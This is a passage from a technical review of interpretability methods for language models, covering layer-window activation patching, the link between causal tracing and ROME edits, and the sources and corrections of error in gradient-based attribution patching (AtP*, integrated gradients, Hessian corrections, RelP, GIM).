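The best set of three includes layer 8, which recovers less than 11% alone. In Llama, no single layer recovers more than 6.7%, so a single-layer sweep would make the layers look as if they have little effect. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since a separate estimate for layers 7, 10 and 11 was 98.4%, with a confidence interval from 84% to 112%. The Llama gap is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

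Testing every set of layers soon takes a lot of compute. A 48-layer model has 17,296 sets of three layers and about 6.5 billion sets of ten, which is one reason to search by blocks instead. A sliding window needs no more runs than a single-layer sweep, but it can detect joint effects only among adjacent layers.

### Traced layers and edited layers

Finding the window where a model recalls a fact may also suggest where to edit that fact. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose the layer for ROME, their editing method, which rewrites the weights of one MLP. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a given fact predicts the layer where that fact is easiest to edit. They traced GPT-J with five-layer windows, used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers, and measured how much each edit raised that answer's probability.

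The tracing effect barely helped predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This is one reason for caution, but the result was much the same for other editing methods, whose success varied more. It also changed little with ten-layer windows, with edits spread over five layers to match the traced window, and when the analysis was limited to facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers. Tracing predicted success best on an artificial task in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised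 subject, as tracing does, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, the tracing results can still be correct, because they describe where the model carries the information on a normal run. But a successful edit at a traced layer is weak evidence for those results, since the same edit would probably have worked at other layers.

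### Windows as a robustness check

Some recent studies patch single layers for their main results and use windows only to check them. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They patched single layers and found that information at the chart's legend stops affecting the answer at an earlier layer than information at the bars and axis. When they patched windows of two and four layers, the effects were larger but the order was the same.

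Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether visual information reaches the final token directly from the image tokens or through the question's text tokens. In their main model, it took the direct route for object recognition and went through the text tokens for spatial relations. Patching windows of adjacent layers did not change these results.

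These checks are useful, but they are easier to pass than a window test on MLP outputs. Both studies patched the residual stream, which already contains everything earlier layers wrote at the patched positions. Overwriting it again one layer later changes little unless attention has moved information into or out of those positions in between. Each MLP output is a separate contribution, so widening the window adds new information at every layer.

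### Choosing a width

Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. The Pythia and Llama results fit this advice. Patching single layers was enough to find a strong set in Pythia, but in Llama the effect became clear only when several layers were patched together.

When a window is necessary, it helps to report several widths along with the sum of the single-layer effects. At one token position in a 48-layer model, widths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 take 192 patched runs per prompt, and the width-1 runs already provide the effects to sum. The sum has to accompany an actual joint patch, because single-layer effects on their own can't reveal an interaction between layers, whether they are measured or estimated from gradients. A peak that stays in place as the window narrows is better evidence of location than one that appears only at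 width 10.

The measured effect is that of patching the whole window. With a ten-layer window, a peak plotted at layer 17 is evidence that restoring the MLPs in layers 13 to 22 together brings back part of the answer. It doesn't show that layer 17 matters more than the other nine, or that all ten are needed.

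## When a gradient estimate of a patch effect is accurate

Attribution patching (AtP) replaces the patched run with a calculation. If the prompt and everything upstream of a component stay fixed, the metric depends only on that component's activation. Activation patching evaluates this function at the clean and corrupted activations and takes the difference. Attribution patching takes the slope at the clean activation and assumes that the function continues in a straight line:

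$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

For a neuron, the change in activation and the gradient are both single numbers. If the activation falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. A head's output in GPT-2 small is a vector of 64 numbers, so the formula multiplies the change and the gradient entry by entry and adds up the products.

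Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, covers the whole model in one calculation because it passes through every activation on its way back from the output.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Backpropagate the metric through the clean run and save the gradient at every activation.
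4. For each component, multiply the difference in activation by the gradient and sum.

The backward pass takes about as much compute as the two forward passes together. Nanda estimated that activation patching every head of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take 30,000 times as much compute as the gradient estimate.

The formula needs a metric with a nonzero gradient at the clean run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this rules out the KL divergence from the clean output. That divergence is at its minimum at the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

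Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging across prompt pairs, so that a component whose effect changes sign between prompts stays in the ranking. The patch effect itself is averaged before the absolute value is taken, so a component with an effect of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest has an average patch effect of 0 but can have an estimate of 1.

### Origin and early expectations

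Nanda introduced attribution patching as a quick way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests, in a blog post about an unfinished project at Anthropic. Similar formulas already existed for pruning networks. Nanda used denoising and therefore took the gradient on the corrupted run.

Nanda expected the gradient estimate to work for small patches, such as the output of one head, and for components near the end of the network. He expected it to do badly on whole residual streams, on token embeddings, on circuits that depend on a few MLPs, and wherever a crucial attention weight starts close to zero or one. A linear estimate also misses interactions between features, as patching one component at a time often does.

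Results from a test on IOI in GPT-2 small mostly matched these guesses. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, but good for the other layer outputs and for heads, including their queries, keys and values. Nanda attributes the poor estimates for the first MLP to GPT-2 small using it as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly to points between two of them.

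### Saturation

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large patch effects but small gradient estimates, and found two common causes of the mismatch. One is saturation, in which the clean activation is on a flat part of a nonlinear function and the corrupted one isn't.

Suppose an attention head chooses between two keys, A and B. Its attention weight on A is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is A's match score minus B's. If patching key A lowers $s$ from 6 in the clean run to −1, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a change of −0.73. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −7 × 0.0025 ≈ −0.017, which is 42 times too small.

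The error depends on the starting point. If the gap starts at −1 and rises to 6, the true change is +0.73, but the slope at −1 is 0.197, so the gradient estimate is +1.38. The same two activations give an overestimate in this direction and a false negative in the other. A gradient estimate can be good for noising and poor for denoising, so checking its accuracy for one is weak evidence of its accuracy for the other.

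Kramár and colleagues saw the false negatives in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, with Beijing replacing Barcelona in the corrupted prompt. Many queries and keys with large patch effects ranked low in the estimates. In many of these cases, the patch changed an attention weight substantially, as the saturation account predicts. Patching a head's value or output doesn't change that head's attention weights, so estimates for these patches avoid this problem within the head.

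### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly and through later components. If these two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, they nearly cancel. The patch effect is then much smaller than either one, and a modest error in estimating either can be larger than the patch effect itself.

Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but 5% too large in magnitude for the indirect effect (−0.9975), the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. If the indirect estimate is instead 5% too small in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0975, almost twice the true value.

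In this example, a 5% error in one slope produces a 95% error in the total, whereas saturation causes a large error only when some slope is badly wrong. Kramár and colleagues checked for cancellation in Pythia-12B by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect (the ratio is 20 in the example above). Two of the three worst false negatives that they attributed to cancellation had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

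These failures affected a small minority of components. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces its effect.

### The size of the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe the error in general terms. Let $\delta$ be the change in a component's activation. A Taylor expansion of the metric around the clean run gives

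$$I(n) - \hat{I}(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the activation changes. The remainder $\Phi$ is cubic in the size of the patch, and $L_3$ bounds how quickly the curvature changes between the original and patched activations.

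Small patches are easier to estimate accurately. In the formula, halving a patch halves the estimate but divides the quadratic error by four, so the relative error also halves.

For attention heads, the quadratic term usually accounts for most of the error. Adding it to the estimate typically removed 72% to 90% of the error in four models, but it doubled the error on the most important heads in Pythia-410M on IOI. The expansion is informative only when the patch is small enough that derivatives at the clean run describe the function along the whole path.

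For the saturated attention weight, the gradient misses a change of about −0.71, and the quadratic term accounts for only −0.06 of it. The decomposition is still correct, but nearly all of the error is in the remainder, because the slope and curvature on a flat stretch of a curve contain almost no information about a steep drop further on.

### Local and whole-network curvature

Kramár and colleagues describe saturation in the nonlinear function immediately after the patched component. Zhang and Wang argue that the main source of error is instead the response of the rest of the network. They compared the second derivative of a neuron's activation function, $f''(z)$, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to the same input $z$. Across three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).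 Using $f''(z)$ to correct the gradient estimates made them far less accurate.

These results show that $f''(z)$ by itself is a poor guide to the error, which is a weaker claim than that the neuron's own nonlinearity hardly matters. If $g$ is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\, g(f(z)) = g''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\, f''(z)$$

In the second term, the local curvature is multiplied by $g'$, the gradient at the neuron's output. Because $g'$ varies from neuron to neuron, the correlation with $f''(z)$ alone could be near zero even if the second term made up almost all of the total curvature.

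Zhang and Wang's error rates suggest that, for neurons, the activation function causes most of the error in the gradient estimate. Patching a corrupted value into a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect on the model as patching in the matching value just after it, but the gradient estimates differ. The median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Only the activation function lies between the two points, so it must be responsible for most of the difference.

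Results from the last layer of Pythia-410M support the same conclusion. In that layer, only a normalization step and a linear map separate a neuron's output from the logits. Even so, when the metric was a raw logit, gradient estimates taken before the activation function had a median error of 33.3%.

GELU, the activation function in these models, shows how such errors arise. It dips slightly below zero for negative inputs before rising. If a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to 1, its output rises by 1.00, from −0.16 to 0.84. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.17, which is too small and has the wrong sign. An estimate taken at the neuron's output uses the true change of 1.00, so it has no error at this step.

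The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. For head outputs, Zhang and Wang are right to look for the source of error downstream, because a head's output goes straight into the residual stream without passing through a nonlinear function of its own. They did not separately patch queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found most of the saturation. Cancellation is also a downstream failure, so the earlier work did not attribute all of the error to local nonlinearity. The general claim that the nonlinearity next to the component matters little does not hold, because it matters a great deal for estimates taken just before it. This is why Kramár and colleagues took their neuron estimates after the activation function.

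### Error by size of unit

The table gives Zhang and Wang's median relative errors on factual prompts, with one token replaced at random to make the corrupted prompt. Dashes mark combinations without a reported figure.

| Unit | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 5.1% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| MLP neuron, after the activation function | – | 4.3% | – |
| MLP neuron, before the activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% | – |
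| Output of a whole MLP | – | – | 45.6% |
| Residual stream | 42.1% | 45.4% | – |

The error of the gradient estimate grows with the size of the unit, except for neurons measured before their activation function. SAE features were the smallest units in the study. For about 2,500 of them in each of two layers of GPT-2 small on IOI, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects.

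Interactions are one reason gradient estimates are less accurate for larger units. Within a layer, gradient estimates add exactly, so the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads and gives no information beyond them. The true effect of patching the layer also includes interactions between heads, which the estimate omits. For a layer of twelve heads, the quadratic error has twelve terms for individual heads and 66 more for pairs of heads.

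Normalization is another source of error for large patches. Before each module reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream to a standard length. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the clean vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1), both already have length 1, so the true output moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But at (1, 0), a small change along the vector's own direction has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The gradient estimate therefore predicts an output of (1, 1), missing the first coordinate's drop from 1 to 0.

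A small patch causes little of this error. If the vector moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the true output is about (0.995, 0.0995) and the gradient predicts (1, 0.1). The same problem explains why estimates for the residual stream were less accurate near the final layer than Nanda expected. Patching the whole stream can change the vector's direction a lot, and the final normalization still applies after the patch. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect because so little computation remains there.

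### Whole layers and windows

Kramár and colleagues tested only neurons and parts of attention heads. They suspected that whole layers and sliding windows would be less linear. They left those units for later work and advised ordinary patching for them in the meantime.

Later tests on single layers support that advice. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared gradient estimates with measured effects for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, using 100 IOI prompt pairs and eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates had almost no linear relationship to the measured effects. A different rule for passing scores backwards reached a correlation of 0.956 on the same patches, so noisy measurements can't explain the gradient estimates' low correlation.

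That result looks much worse than Nanda's for GPT-2 small, where the estimates were good for every MLP except the first. The difference in model size might explain the gap, but one very wrong estimate for the first MLP could also lower the correlation even if the other estimates were good. Recomputing the correlation without that layer would help check this. The 45.6% median error for MLP outputs in Qwen suggests that the problem isn't limited to one layer, because one extreme value has little effect on a median.

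Gradient estimates can be summed within a layer but not across a window of several layers. For example, the gradient at layer 16 includes the route through layer 17, but a patch that overwrites both layers closes that route. A proper first-order estimate for the window has to block such routes during the backward pass, whereas summing the usual single-layer estimates leaves them in. A sweep of windows also takes so few patched runs that gradient estimates would save little compute.

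### Error rates on edges and important heads

Syed and colleagues made the first comparison of estimated and measured effects for edges, using a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. When the researchers gradually moved the worst-estimated edges from the clean to the corrupted activation, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overstated the total change.

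This figure, which concerns edges in one small model on one task, is now mainly of historical interest. The estimates were still useful despite the poor fit. On two of three tasks, ranking edges by their estimates was better than ACDC, which measures edges by patching, at recovering the circuits that researchers had traced by hand.

Zhang and Wang report more recent error rates for heads in 14 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they averaged the absolute errors of plain attribution patching over the five heads with the largest patch effects, then divided by the range of effects across all heads. The results ranged from 7% to 69%.

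| Task | Models tested | Error on the five largest heads |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15–22% |
| Greater-than | 4 | 7–44% |
| Factual recall | 5 | 42–69% |

The lowest figure, for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, may be unreliable because the task requires patching a two-digit number as one token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. The next lowest figure is 15%.

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On factual recall, Gemma-2-9B had an error of 61% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had 42%. However, the IOI prompts swapped one name for another, while the other two tasks used a random replacement token, so some of the difference between tasks may come from how much the corruption changed the prompt.

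These rates are much higher than the 4% to 7% medians for all heads. The two measures have different denominators, but errors do also concentrate in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), the four worst-estimated components accounted for 80% of the total error. The median error can therefore be low even when errors are large on the heads a researcher most wants to know about.

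### Rank, sign and size

Estimated effects can be the wrong size and still rank components in roughly the right order. The table compares the error on the five heads with the largest effects with two measures of ranking from Zhang and Wang. Kendall's τ compares the order of all pairs of heads after averaging over prompts, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The last column gives the average share of the top five heads that the estimates identify on a single prompt.

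| Model and task | Error on the five largest heads | Kendall's τ, all heads | Top five found on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18% | 0.57 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 17% | 0.65 | 87% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 0.35 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44% | 0.69 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 0.72 | 47% |

The gradient estimate's overall ranking of heads is the best in the table for Gemma on factual recall, but it misses more than half of the top five on a typical prompt. Kendall's τ counts every pair of heads equally, and most heads have small effects, so it depends little on the few at the top. The share of the top five that the estimate identifies is more relevant for finding important components.

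Averaging over prompts improves the ranking considerably. When averaged over the whole prompt set, the estimates identified all five heads with the largest effects, both for Gemma on factual recall and for GPT-2 on greater-than. A ranking is therefore most trustworthy for small units, over many prompt pairs, and for components whose scores are far from the cutoff. Kramár and colleagues found that the estimates were only somewhat less useful for a pair of unrelated text passages than for carefully matched prompts.

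Gradient estimates can rank most components well and still miss an important one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top 20 heads by estimated effect included 19 of the true top 20. The missing one was head 11 in layer 4, which has the seventh-largest effect. Its measured effect was 0.765, but its estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th.

An estimate's sign is more reliable than its size, because the sign can be wrong only if the error is larger than the true effect. Saturation often leaves the sign intact. In the attention example, the estimate was 42 times too small but still negative, because the attention weight falls steadily as the gap closes. Cancellation is more likely to flip the sign. In the cancellation example, overstating the indirect effect by 6% instead of 5% would turn the estimate negative. Estimates taken before a GELU can also have the wrong sign, as can those for backup heads,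 which Nanda found respond very nonlinearly when a patch disables the head they replace. The sign is therefore fairly reliable for a head or post-activation neuron with a clearly nonzero estimate, but nearly meaningless when the estimate is close to zero.

Trusting the estimated size of the effect requires the most conditions. The patch must be small relative to the residual stream and must not feed directly into a strongly curved function. Having few layers left after the patch also helps. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang's estimate of how fast the curvature changes fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. The ratio of the quadratic term to the gradient estimate gives some warning, without any patching, that the gradient estimate may be inaccurate.

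Using more prompts improves the estimated size of an effect much less than it improves the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to have the same sign across prompts, so averaging leaves much of it. Errors of 15% or more are normal for the few heads at the top of a ranking, so a researcher who wants to report how much each of these heads contributes has to patch it.

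## Corrections to the gradient estimate

Several methods make gradient estimates more accurate, most by targeting a particular source of error. Patching one component takes one forward pass, so a correction that needs even one extra backward pass per component takes more compute than measuring the effect exactly. A correction saves compute only if each extra pass serves many components.

### Recomputing the attention weights

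Kramár and colleagues add two corrections to attribution patching and call the result AtP\*. One of them, the query-key fix, deals with saturated attention. Patching a query or key changes a head's attention weights, and the new weights then affect the rest of the model. The fix computes the new weights exactly and uses gradients only for what follows:

$$\hat{I}_{QK}(n) = \sum_{q} \big(w_q^{\text{patched}} - w_q^{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_q}$$

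Here $w_q$ is the list of attention weights at position $q$. Patching a query changes the weights only at its own position, while patching a key can change them at every position that attends to it.

In the earlier saturation example, patching key A lowered the weight on A by 0.73, but the gradient predicted a drop of only 0.017. Suppose moving all the attention from B to A would raise the metric by 2. The fix then changes the estimated patch effect from −0.035 to −1.46.

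For queries, the fix combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the model's usual attention step. Keys are harder, because recomputing all the weights for each key takes time that grows with the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key changes only one match score per query, and the weights on the other positions rescale by the same factor. Kramár and colleagues use this to give a version for keys that takes no more compute than ordinary attention. The whole fix takes less than two extra forward passes, however many queries and keys there are.

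The fix does not correct the estimates for values, head outputs or neurons. It also treats everything after the patched head as linear, so it still misses saturation in a later head that receives the changed output. Still, it accounted for most of AtP\*'s reduction in false negatives among attention components in Pythia-12B.

### Dropping layers from the backward pass

The other part of AtP\*, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes any effect that travels through the layer. The score on a prompt pair is

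$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|$$

where $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped.

In the earlier cancellation example, the direct effect was 1.00 and the estimated indirect effect was −0.9975, so the estimated total was 0.0025, while the true effect was 0.05. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one.

| Layer dropped | Runs | Estimate in each run |
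|---|---|---|
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 1 | 1.00 |
| The component's own layer | 1 | 0 |
| Any other layer | 10 | 0.0025 |

The score is (1.00 + 0 + 0.025) / 11 ≈ 0.09. This is almost twice the true effect but 37 times the plain estimate, so the component is much less likely to be left out of verification. Dividing by 11 instead of 12 makes up for the run that drops the component's own layer.

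GradDrop helps less in deeper models, because a larger share of the runs leave the cancellation in place. With 48 layers, the score in this example falls to 0.024. GradDrop also can't separate two opposing effects that travel through the same layer, since each run drops the whole layer. It can create false positives too. If the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, the true effect is zero, but the 12-layer score is still 0.09.

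GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes for each prompt pair. In GPT-2 small, that takes about as much compute as 24 forward passes, compared with 2,160 for a full head sweep of the IOI prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that this initial compute makes GradDrop look worse in comparisons of total compute, though the method still helps avoid false negatives.

Zhang and Wang tested their own implementation of AtP\* on Pythia-410M, where it lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is weak evidence about the original method. Their version of GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, and they say it uses the same compute as plain attribution patching, which would be impossible if it ran one backward pass per layer.

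### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient at the clean activation with an average of gradients taken at points between the clean and corrupted activations. If only one component's activation changes along this path, the estimate approaches that component's exact patch effect as the number of points grows. In the saturated attention example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimated change of −0.737, close to the true −0.729.

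However, moving one component at a time takes too much compute to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head individually would take about a thirtieth of the compute and give exact effects.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which avoids this extra computation by interpolating only the token embeddings from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. The model recomputes its activations at each step, and every edge is scored from the averaged gradients. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used five steps, so scoring the whole graph took about five forward and backward passes. A variant that interpolates each layer's activations separately needs about five passes per layer,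 or 60 in GPT-2 small.

Moving everything at once also changes what the score measures. Suppose components $x$ and $y$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The metric is $xy$ if the behaviour needs both components, and $x + y - xy$ if either is enough.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of patching $x$ alone | −1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient estimate for $x$ | −1 | 0 |
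| Averaged gradient for $x$, with both moving | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exact effect of patching both | −1 | −1 |

The plain estimate gives the exact effect of a single patch in both cases. The averaged gradient gives each component half of the joint effect, which is wrong for a single patch. But in the second case it detects two components that matter together, which single patches miss. EAP-IG is therefore better for choosing a set of edges for a circuit than for estimating the effect of one patch.

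The straight path used by EAP-IG can cross regions where the gradient is almost zero. CircuitKIT, by Seth and colleagues, includes EAP-GP, a method that can improve the scores in such cases but takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the quadratic term from the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{HVP}}(n) = \hat{I}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

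The full Hessian $H$ would be far too large to compute, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$. A first backward pass gives the gradient. Taking the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ gives a single number, and differentiating that number in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$.

For large patches, they split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. The remainder in each step is at most $L_3(\lVert\delta\rVert/K)^3/6$, so the total is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$. Using five steps instead of one takes five times the compute and makes this bound 25 times smaller.

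The saturation example shows why the steps matter.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean activation | −0.017 |
| One-step HVP | −0.077 |
| Five-step HVP | −0.755 |
| Exact value | −0.729 |

One step barely helps because the slope and curvature are both tiny at the starting point. With five steps, the method reaches the steep part of the curve and measures the slope there.

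The next table gives Zhang and Wang's error rates for the five heads with the largest patch effects. The last column is for integrated gradients run separately for each head with ten steps, which they considered infeasible for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
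| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In GPT-2, one step was enough to improve the ranking. It moved head 11 in layer 4, which the plain estimate had missed, from 27th to 12th, though the head's estimated effect was still only about half its measured effect.

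On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the patches being too large for the expansion around the clean activation, so the quadratic term overshoots. Five steps brought the error slightly below that of the plain estimate.

The remaining errors on factual recall are harder to explain. Integrated gradients for one head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on IOI in Pythia-410M its error rose from 17.26% with ten steps to 18.47% with 35. On factual recall, it left almost the same error as the five-step HVP, even though the two methods approximate the path differently. These results suggest that curvature isn't the main cause of the remaining error. The estimates and measurements may differ in some other way, such as what each one patches. Until someone finds the cause, the small gains on factual recall are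 weak evidence that the task is unusually nonlinear.

The benefit of the correction also depends on the type of unit. A single step reduced the median error by 72–90% for heads and 56–67% for neurons measured before their activation function. For neurons measured after it, the reduction was only 2–7%, so there is little reason to apply the correction to them.

The main problem is the amount of compute required. Zhang and Wang describe computing the correction for all components together, in two backward passes per prompt. But a single Hessian-vector product for all heads gives head $i$ the sum $\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other head. Isolating the head's own term, $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i$, requires a separate product for each head. Their runs on the larger models took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, or at least 43 seconds per prompt,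 which is much more consistent with separate passes for each head than with two passes for all of them.

Two backward passes take about as much compute as four forward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass. So if a researcher needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each head, patching takes less compute and is exact. The version for all heads together takes little compute, but like EAP-IG it includes joint effects.

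### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested on whole layers, changes how the backward pass treats certain operations. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. RelP takes no more compute than plain attribution patching.

- **Normalization:** treat the number that rescales the residual stream as a constant.
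- **Activation functions:** GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. Treat that factor as a constant and use it in place of the slope.
- **Gated MLPs:** where a model multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, give each half of the gradient.
- **Linear operations:** use the ordinary gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the ordinary gradient for attention, although a special rule for it exists.

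RelP's normalization rule, which treats the vector's length as constant, explains much of the improvement on large patches. In the earlier toy example, a patch moved a vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the gradient wrongly predicted an output of (1, 1). The rule correctly predicts (0, 1) because the patch doesn't change the vector's length. The rule fails when a patch changes the length but not the direction. Moving from (1, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the normalized output unchanged, as the gradient predicts, but the rule predicts that the output doubles.

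The activation rule is a less accurate correction. In the earlier GELU example, the true change is 1.00 and the gradient predicts −0.17. RelP predicts +0.32, which has the right sign but is much too small.

The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with measured patch effects on 100 IOI prompt pairs. Each cell gives the correlation for the plain gradient estimate first, then for RelP.

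| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP was more accurate than the gradient estimate in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where the gradient estimate was already very good. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs, but even RelP was only moderately accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

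The gradient correlation for MLP outputs is low even in GPT-2 small. This makes it more likely that a very wrong estimate for the first MLP, rather than model size, lowered the correlation in GPT-2 Large.

These correlations don't show whether RelP estimates the size of an effect accurately, because doubling every score would leave them unchanged. They also come from one task and cover whole layers rather than individual heads. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of SAE features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using much less compute.

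### Estimating joint effects with GIM

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents another set of changes to the backward pass, called gradient interaction modifications (GIM). GIM mainly addresses a form of redundancy inside attention. If a head attends to two positions that hold the same information, lowering one match score moves attention to the other position, and the output hardly changes.

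Suppose a head has match scores of 4, 4 and 0 for three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.991. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 changes the output by −0.009, while lowering both changes it by −0.324. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of −0.018 for lowering one score, which is small, like the true effect.

GIM computes the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, as if the scores were half as far apart. In this example the prediction becomes −0.059, which is about seven times the effect of changing one score but reflects some of the effect of changing both. Edin and colleagues intend this because they want the prediction to reflect that the two positions matter together.

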